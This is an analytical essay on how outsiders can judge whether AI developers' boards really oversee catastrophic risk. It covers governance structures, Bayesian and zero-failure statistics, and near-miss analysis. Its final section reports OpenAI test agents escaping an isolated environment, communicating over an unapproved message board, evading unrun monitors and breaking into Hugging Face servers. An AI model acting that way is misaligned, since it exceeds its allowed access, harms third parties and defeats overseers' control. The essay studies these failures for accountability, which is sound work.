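# Judging Board Oversight of Catastrophic AI Risk Before Any Catastrophe

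## What does a board oversee at an AI developer, and what would good oversight be?

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a corporation. It appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions, while the executives run the company from day to day. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, directors have also taken on oversight of catastrophic risk. These companies accept that future models could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a rare event that causes mass casualties or comparable harm, such as an attack with a pathogen that an AI model helped to design. Overseeing that risk means learning how management handles it, questioning management, and changing what management does where needed.

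No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so outsiders have very little basis for telling a capable board from a useless one. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, because they have the most unusual governance arrangements and have attracted the most public debate.

### Directors, managers and safety frameworks

Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its own governance describes how a corporate board normally works. The board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else. Directors answer to the stockholders, who elect them, can remove them and can sue them for neglecting their duties. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock, which further aligns their interests with the stockholders'. Anthropic was worried about members of the public who would suffer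 from an AI disaster. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain with the company over price and terms, they have no contract with it and nothing to bargain with.

Most directors of large companies are outsiders with other work. One of Anthropic's directors runs the drug company Novartis. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, was also head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when O'Brien (2025) interviewed him for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. One reason to choose outsiders is that someone with a career elsewhere has less to lose by annoying the chief executive. But an outside director typically gives a company only a few days a month, has no staff there, and learns about it mainly from papers prepared by the managers the board is meant to oversee. Delaware law, under which both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, protects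 directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Even if nobody lies, managers can summarize a worrying test result until a long technical appendix becomes one line on a slide.

The main document directors have for overseeing catastrophic risk is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting such risk from its models. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, sets thresholds for them, commits the company to testing models against those thresholds, and prescribes safeguards for any model that crosses one. It also assigns responsibility for decisions, and directors are rarely the first to decide. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, described how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides these responsibilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the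 risks and recommends safeguards, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and a committee of directors can step in. Directors therefore have to monitor a decision that someone else makes and know when to intervene.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fuller account of those conditions. The foundation's board appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors.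 On safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and thought the safety and security rule was the most important.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the foundation's board. Its central power is to require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the thresholds in the safety framework would permit release. The same memorandum requires the for-profit company and the foundation to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. This seems stronger than the step-in power in the Preparedness Framework, because an action that needs approval can't go ahead until the committee agrees, whereas a step-in power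 lets it proceed unless the committee intervenes. A busy or poorly informed committee would therefore do much more harm if it had only the power to step in. The memorandum alone does not establish which power applies to an ordinary release.

The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything more they get about safety. But if management doesn't tell the directors about a problem, his right to the same information won't reveal it. The company must also give the foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models, and the foundation's board makes the final decision in any dispute over what is reasonable, but using that access well requires somebody at the foundation who knows what to ask for.

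The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same powers and adds that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, had to be people who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays" until the company meets certain mitigations, though he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority, but no clause requires anyone to report how the committee uses that authority.

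### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Its distinctive body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, set out the arrangement. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, four of seven. The seven co-founders hold another special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

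Trustees therefore influence the company mostly by choosing directors and giving advice. They have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions. Before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Unlike the SSC, the trust cannot veto a release. If trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

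It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's directors themselves decide on releases. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" about transformative AI. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly required deferring to the board on such questions. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which at the time of the filing consisted of Novartis's Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus.

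The trust's majority has several qualifications, and they matter to anyone who reads "independent trust controls the board" and stops there.

- One of the trust's four seats was empty in October 2026. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom stockholders had, and under the certificate of incorporation then in force, loops noted, the chief executive broke ties.
- The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the matter to a vote of employees. This comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relayed reporting by TechCrunch. KSL reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Because the trust's control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, the committee need not be independent of management.
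- Large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent under the "failsafe" provisions of 2023. After the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Both could be right if well-chosen directors turn out to provide that check. But the trust cannot easily produce a visible decision about a particular model for outsiders to examine later.

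### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Three other large American developers have more conventional structures. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta are listed companies, so each must disclose who its directors are, what committees its board has and how votes are divided among its stockholders. Founders hold special voting shares at both, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced part of Anthropic's design to such precedents. Google DeepMind and Meta have published safety frameworks, as did Elon Musk's xAI before it became SpaceX's AI unit. American disclosure rules do not generally require a company to publish board minutes, the papers directors read before a model's release, or any objections they raised, so an outsider can often find out who sits on a committee without learning what it has done.

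### Genuine and ceremonial oversight

A board can use a formal power and still fail to change what the company does. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about safety, so the episode is poor evidence of how that board would have handled a dangerous model.

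A better definition of genuine oversight is that the directors would change what the company does if the facts called for it. Suppose a board committee reviews test results for a new model, finds that the model gives little help with biological weapons, and lets the release proceed. Had the results been alarming, a committee exercising genuine oversight would have stopped the release or changed the safeguards. A ceremonial committee would also have held meetings and produced reports, but the release would have gone ahead, perhaps after a longer discussion. Because the actual results were reassuring, both kinds of committee would have behaved the same way.

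The words "because of its directors" exclude cases where a company behaves well but its board's oversight contributes nothing. For example, the chief executive might have stopped the dangerous model even without a board, and the weakness in oversight would then show under a less careful successor. A board can also have real influence without visibly rejecting anything, since managers who know that directors would refuse a reckless release may never propose one.

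Sincerity is not enough either. For bad facts to change a decision, someone has to run the right test, the result has to reach the directors, the directors have to understand it, and the executives have to obey them. If any step fails, the oversight is ceremonial in effect, however conscientious the directors are. Real boards presumably fall somewhere between the two types, and might respond to a flagrant danger while missing an ambiguous one. The sharp contrast is a simplification, but it helps in asking the right question, which is whether bad facts would change a decision. Just after the 2025 agreements, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, drew a similar contrast when he told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal or could be "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

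Outsiders can't test what a board would have decided if the facts had been worse, so they rely on what they can observe. Outcome evidence is evidence about a board drawn from whether harm happened. A process indicator is an observable feature of how the board works, such as a committee's charter or how often it meets. Either kind may be informative or worthless, and there is a standard way to work out which.

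### How much an observation should change one's mind

Suppose you move into a flat with an old smoke alarm that you think is as likely to work as not. Its green light is on. Suppose also that 95 in 100 working alarms show the light, but so do 80 in 100 useless ones, because their batteries are fine and only their sensors have died. The light is then about 1.2 times as probable if the alarm works as if it does not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and because it is close to 1, the light should barely change your estimate. Then you burn some toast and the alarm goes off. If 60 in 100 working alarms would sound at burnt toast and only 2 in 100 useless ones would, the ratio is 30.

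The rule for updating is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so an even chance is odds of 1 to 1. The green light alone raises the odds to about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 54%. The toast alone raises them to 30 to 1, or 97%. Silence over the burnt toast would have lowered the probability to 29%, because its ratio is 40 to 98, or about 0.4.

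For a board, the likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if oversight is genuine, divided by how probable it is if oversight is ceremonial. A discriminating sign is an observation whose ratio is well above or well below 1. Knowing that good boards do something is therefore not enough, because ceremonial boards may do it too. Good boards have safety committees, for example, but having one is a discriminating sign only if few ceremonial boards have one.

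The rule also helps when people disagree. A critic and an admirer of OpenAI may start from very different prior odds but agree on the ratio for a particular observation. They should then change their odds by the same factor, though they may still end far apart. The ratios are the weak point, because no one has a sample of AI developers' boards, already sorted into genuine and ceremonial, from which to count. Any figure for a board is therefore a judgement. Observations can also overlap, and someone may multiply the ratios for several signs only if each sign adds something new even after assuming that the oversight is genuine or that it is ceremonial. A charter, a committee and a meeting schedule that the same lawyers drew up in the same week are closer to one sign than to three.

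### Who has to judge

Regulators have the best formal access, at least to OpenAI. Under the memorandum, members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California Attorney General twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, and it pays for the experts the Attorney General hires to examine the change. These notice rights cover the corporate structure but not model releases.

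Investors have to judge because they carry the financial risk, and those who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 got little say over who directs the company. Most of their power is the ability to sell. Employees are closer to the facts and have more leverage than their formal rights give them, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Anthropic's employees now also hold a class of stock with votes on a few matters. But an employee may know that a test went badly without knowing whether any director heard about it.

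The public has the most at stake in how an AI developer is governed but sees the least of that governance. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. She also worried that many directors of OpenAI's foundation sit on the for-profit board as well, where the prospect of profit could sway them. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

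## What does a record without catastrophe show?

Every AI developer can point out that none of its models has caused a catastrophe. Surgeons have made similar claims about new operations, and medical researchers worked out long ago how to assess them. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A complication that has not occurred in a series may still occur in the next patient, and how common it could be depends on how many patients the series included.

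### What a few clean years rule out

Suppose a company has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The probability of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run needs a lot of luck. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

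95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials, using the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the treatment has brought the rate below 31%. Seven patients are enough only because 31% is a high rate.

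After five years without a catastrophe, the 95% confidence upper bound on the annual chance of one is about 45%. A company that caused a catastrophe every third year on average would still have a 13% chance of going five years without one. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean years. The boards in question have much shorter records. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has one full clean year on its present legal footing, which at the same confidence level rules out only annual rates above 95%.

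A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper bound at 3/n. Taking logarithms of the equation above gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound becomes 3/n. With few observations, the bound on p is always too large for this approximation to be accurate. Eypasch and colleagues gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

| Clean years | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
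|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Counting in months doesn't help, because sixty months without a catastrophe give an upper bound on the risk of about 4.9% a month, which compounds to 45% a year.

The 45% is an upper bound, which is easy to misread as an estimate. The record would look the same if the true rate were one in a million. An estimate requires combining the record with a prior, a view of the rate held before seeing the record, and with so few observations it depends mostly on that prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) showed this with a dye used in X-ray imaging. An older dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of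 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Starting from a prior centred on the old dye's risk lowered the bound to 0.11%.

Priors meant to express ignorance give very different estimates when no catastrophe has happened yet. After five years without one, a common prior under which every rate is equally likely implies a 14% chance of catastrophe in the next year, while the Jeffreys prior implies 8%. Neither estimate deserves much trust, because both priors start from a 50% chance of catastrophe each year.

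### Two boards compared

Judging a board requires comparing it with another. Suppose a company with a genuine board has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and one with a ceremonial board has a 2% chance. These figures are invented, but a board that cut the risk to a quarter would be doing its job very well.

The first company has a 97.5% chance of five clean years (0.995^5) and the second a 90.4% chance (0.98^5). The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, lower than the 1.2 for the green light on the old smoke alarm. Someone who thought the board equally likely to be genuine or ceremonial should raise their probability that it is genuine from 50% to 52%.

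Each further year without a catastrophe multiplies the ratio by about 1.015. Reaching a ratio of 10, which would move the same person from 50% to 91%, takes about 152 company-years without a catastrophe, where a company-year is one company operating for one year. But over 152 years, even the company with the genuine board has a 53% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

Five clean years do count against more extreme accusations. If a critic claims that a company's board leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of five clean years is 1 in 32. Such a record is about 31 times more likely under the genuine board, so the critic should back down. But most serious criticism of AI developers doesn't depend on a rate anywhere near 50%. A 2% yearly chance of mass casualties would be intolerable in almost any other industry, and five clean years barely count against that possibility.

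Now suppose that a catastrophe does happen. In any given year, a catastrophe is four times as probable under the ceremonial board as under the genuine one, so starting from even odds, the probability that the board is genuine drops to 20%. It would take about 91 years without a catastrophe to cancel that drop. The probability is still well above zero because a catastrophe can also happen under a genuine board.

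Some philosophers would discount even the 1.08. They argue that people can only observe histories in which someone survived, so humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that extinction was unlikely. Others reply that survival was still more probable if the risk was low, so it counts as evidence like any other observation. The dispute matters little for boards, because most catastrophes in the sense used here would leave many survivors to record them.

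### Why clean operation cannot prove very high reliability

Engineers ran into this problem when software began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how long anyone would have to watch a program run before believing that it met such a standard. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate who has seen the program run for t hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

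t / (t + s)

The formula gives a 50% chance that a clean record will continue for as long as it has already lasted. An observer would need to see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds on another billion. For an AI developer with five clean years, the formula gives a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the next five. Anyone who finds that too gloomy, as most people would, is basing their confidence on something other than the clean record.

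Littlewood and Strigini drew much the same conclusion about software. Someone who wants to be confident that a program will typically run for a million hours before failing, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe this before the test starts. They accepted that strong prior beliefs could be legitimate if they had a scientific basis, but thought claims for particular software development methods rarely had one.

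In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result from classical statistics. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

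Later researchers tried to make more use of prior knowledge without letting assessors assume whatever suits them. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The assessor then reports the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the benefit for self-driving cars. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are no deadlier than the average American driver. An assessor who already has 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the average driver needs only 69 million.

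Bishop and colleagues also calculated how much an accident-free past supports confidence in an accident-free future. To be 95% confident that a system will run without accidents for as long again as it already has, an assessor must start out at least 82% confident that it has no dangerous fault at all. The required starting confidence rises to 92% if the future period is five times as long as the past one, and to about 95% if it is a hundred times as long, at which point the past record adds almost nothing. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be starting out at least 82% confident that the company could never cause a catastrophe, and an assessor who could justify that would hardly need the clean record.

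These methods are still useful for modest claims. Bishop and colleagues recommend putting a few vehicles on the road, waiting, and then adding more, so that each stage provides evidence for taking a limited risk in the next. A developer can release a model to a small group of users for the same reason. But a staged rollout works only if later stages resemble earlier ones.

### Each new model changes the risk

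The calculations so far assumed that p stays the same from year to year. But AI developers release new models several times a year, and a more capable model may be able to help with a weapon that its predecessor could not. Five years without a catastrophe, if every model was too weak to cause one, are no evidence about how the board would handle a model capable of causing one. Butler and Finelli noted that a changing failure rate makes testing even harder, since the tester has to learn how the rate changes as well as what it is.

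Evidence of safe operation can lose much of its value after even a mild change in conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city in winter and is about to drive there, unchanged, in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In its worked example, 1,000 clean traffic situations in winter provide only as much evidence as about 120 in summer. The paper leaves changes to the car's software for future work. AI developers do change the software, and they often have reason to expect the new version to be more dangerous.

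Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied the replacement of one system by another that is thought to be better. In their simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's failure probability exactly and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. The most pessimistic expected failure probability for the new system is then

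1 − (1 − old failure probability) × c

Suppose the old AI model carried exactly a 0.5% risk of catastrophe over a year, and experts are 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The formula gives a 10.45% risk for the new model. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt, because the method assumes that if the new model is worse, it will certainly cause a catastrophe. That assumption is far too harsh for most real cases, but the example shows that a good record with the old model can't compensate for serious doubt about the new one.

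When use is growing, a clean record supports confidence for a shorter period, even if the models never change. Bishop and colleagues found that if a record supports confidence over a future period five times its length when the number of cars is fixed, it does so for only about 1.45 times its length when new cars join the fleet at a steady rate. AI use can grow faster than that. If use of a company's models doubles every year, the sixth year contains slightly more use than the first five combined (32 units against 31). A risk that rises with use would then have more opportunity to appear in the sixth year than it had in all five clean years.

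### The board is one safeguard among many

Even a perfectly measured rate of catastrophe would reflect the work of the whole company and everyone outside it who helps to prevent harm. A bad decision by the board can lead to mass deaths only if engineers build a dangerous model, the company's tests miss the danger or executives ignore it, and someone manages to misuse the model. That misuse may fail because the attacker is incompetent or a supplier refuses to sell the materials.

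Suppose that in 2% of years, a model that would cause a catastrophe gets past everyone else, and only the board can stop it. The ceremonial board above never stops such a model, so the company's annual risk of catastrophe is 2%. The genuine board stops three out of four, which reduces the annual risk to 0.5%.

Suppose the ceremonial board were instead at a company with a much better safety team, where a model of this kind gets through in only 0.2% of years. The risk there would be lower than at the company with the genuine board, so anyone who judged the boards by comparing the two companies' records over a long enough period would conclude that the ceremonial board was better. It would also be harder to tell whether the careful company's board was genuine. A genuine board there would cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.05%, and distinguishing it from a ceremonial one with a likelihood ratio of 10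 would take more than 1,500 company-years.

Several safeguards can be much more likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent, and a long record without a joint failure may not reveal this. Butler and Finelli examined the problem in software, where engineers sometimes have separate teams write two or three versions of a program so that one can catch another's mistakes. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the programmers tend to make the same mistakes, the true figure might be once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times as often. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure in either case.

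A board's safeguards can share a weakness in the same way. If the safety team relies on a test that misses a certain danger, and the directors rely on a summary of that test, both will approve the release. Years of releases without harm could occur whether the two checks are independent or both depend on the same test.

### Does pooling companies or years help?

Combining the records of several developers provides more evidence. Five companies with five clean years each have 25 company-years, which lowers the upper bound on the yearly risk from 45% to about 11%. The likelihood ratio favoring a yearly risk of 0.5% over one of 2% rises from 1.08 to about 1.46. Ten companies would need about 15 clean years each to reach a ratio of 10.

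The pooled record can help a regulator judge whether AI developers in general cause a catastrophe every few years. But the 11% applies to the average company, and the ratio compares the case where all five boards are genuine with the case where all five are ceremonial. Suppose four companies each have a yearly risk of 0.5% and the fifth has a risk of 20%. There is a 30% chance that all five will get through five years without a catastrophe. If they did, pooling would make the fifth company look much safer than it is.

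Littlewood and colleagues discussed a more careful way to pool data, which treats each system's failure rate as a random draw from a common population. The assessor uses older systems to learn about the population, then applies the result to a new system. This works for nearly identical machines in nearly identical conditions, but they warned that such similarity is often hard to demonstrate for software. It would be even harder to demonstrate for AI developers, which differ in their models, customers, safety teams and boards' legal powers.

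The companies differ too much for one record to describe them all, but they also resemble each other in ways that weaken the pooled record. They train models by similar methods, hire from the same small group of researchers and often test for the same dangers. If they share a blind spot, 25 company-years provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

Pooling successive models from the same company has similar problems. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. An observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed the next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five models without a catastrophe, that is 6/7, or about 86%. They thought even this formula was probably too optimistic, because it treats every project as equally difficult. That assumption fits AI poorly, since new models are usually more capable than old ones.

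Above all, pooling the records can't help anyone choose between boards. Every developer has had zero catastrophes, so the records differ only slightly, in how long each company has been operating. Comparing boards by outcomes would require events that happen more often and turn out differently at different companies, which is why safety researchers in other industries count lesser incidents.

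## Can near misses stand in for missing catastrophes?

Precursors are events that share causes with a catastrophe and could have been an early stage of one. They happen often enough to study, and investigators can work out from each one which safeguards failed and which remained.

### How a nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has studied precursors to reactor core damage, which can release radioactive material. For each event at an American plant, analysts take a diagram of the sequence of failures that would lead to core damage. They treat the failures that happened as certain and give every remaining safeguard its usual probability of failing. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would lead to core damage.

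Suppose a plant loses its outside power while one of its two backup generators is taken apart for maintenance. The other generator fails to start one time in 50, and operators then fail to restore power soon enough one time in 10. The conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. Nobody is hurt, but the event exceeds the commission's threshold of 1 in 1,000 for a "significant" precursor. For a hidden fault, analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid to a thin inner lining. The programme estimated the added risk at about 6 in 1,000.

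These scores provide more information than a clean record. A hundred reactor-years without core damage only rule out a yearly risk above about 3%, at 95% confidence. But if those years included ten events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of damaging the core, the expected number of accidents is 0.1, which suggests a yearly risk of around 0.1%. The estimate depends on the diagram and omits any sequence of failures that nobody thought to draw.

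AI developers have no agreed diagram of how a catastrophe would unfold, and no failure rates to put in one. An analyst can still ask about a near miss which safeguards had already failed, and whether the rest held by design or by luck.

### Small accidents can have different causes from large ones

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the no-injury accidents at the bottom would reduce the major injuries at the top.

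Near misses can stand in for catastrophes only if the same causes produce both. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a low rate of personal injuries had given BP a misleading picture of the risk of fires and explosions. Measures that prevent common injuries, such as handrails and gloves, don't prevent a tower from being overfilled with flammable liquid.

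Most AI incidents are poor stand-ins for a catastrophe. A chatbot that insults a customer or invents a court case has little in common with one that helps to design a pathogen. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. If one gets out of a test environment while nobody is watching, that is a better candidate for a precursor, because the developer would rely on the same containment, monitoring and staff if the model were far more dangerous.

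Even well-chosen incidents are hard to compare between companies, because outsiders see only the reports:

reports = events × share detected × share of detected events reported

Suppose one company has 30 near misses in a year, detects 75% of them and reports 80% of those, so outsiders count 18. Another has 100, detects 25% and reports 40% of those, so outsiders count 10. The second company looks safer even though it had more than three times as many near misses. A board that pushes for better monitoring and honest reporting will therefore probably make its company look worse for a while. Tying managers' bonuses to a low count may make a company look better without preventing any near misses.

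### People often learn the wrong lesson from luck

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and much better than the one whose mission failed.

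In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a dust storm threatened. Everyone had the same information about the odds of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made the danger feel smaller.

However, the same researchers and Matthew Cronin later found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like one that the system had withstood. Directors usually hear about a near miss from managers, who choose which way to describe it.

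The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower version of the problem in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers analysed the damage and came to accept more of it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures and documented their decisions, so an overseer who checked only the paperwork would have judged the organisation diligent.

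### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, so it ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents stuck on very hard tasks got onto the internet and looked for the answers there. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

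The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI's safeguards had already failed, and the harm seems to have stayed small largely because the agents were looking for test answers.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 that supplies most of the dates:

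| Date (2026) | What happened | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; the test continues | On-call responders |
| July 5 | A second alert leads to the discovery of an administrator-level takeover of an internal service | Incident responders and their leaders |
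| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests after making repairs | The same leaders, who were unaware of the message board's significance |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | The public |
| July 19–20 | A third alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | Executives, who receive regular reports from then on |
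| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| July 24 | OpenAI states that the SSC is overseeing its review | The SSC, by this date at the latest |

Fifty-four days passed between the first sighting and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents within about a day and told the public the day after. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gave the company some credit for this, though Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities. OpenAI took longer to shut down the models. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25 and shut down another version from the same family on July 29.

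Internal communication failed before the attack. On June 27 the on-call staff linked the suspicious activity to agents using a message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the second alert did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

### OpenAI's account and its critics

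OpenAI conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used "should have" instead and listed weak escalation among the causes. OpenAI also admitted that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

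Hindsight makes a warning look clearer than it was at the time, which is a partial defence of the on-call staff's decision on June 27. It is a weaker defence of the restart on July 7, because by then responders knew about the takeover of an internal service. Not For Private Gain quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". That sounds like the normalisation of deviance, but a single remark can't establish that staff had come to accept such behaviour. They may instead have failed to connect events that different teams had seen.

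Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to treating the agents as the culprits and describe the incident as a 64-day series of operational failures in which people repeatedly chose to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, goes further, writing that an OpenAI team saw the message board and decided not to pass the information up. OpenAI's account supports the claim that the information did not reach the leaders who needed it, but does not establish that anyone decided to withhold it.

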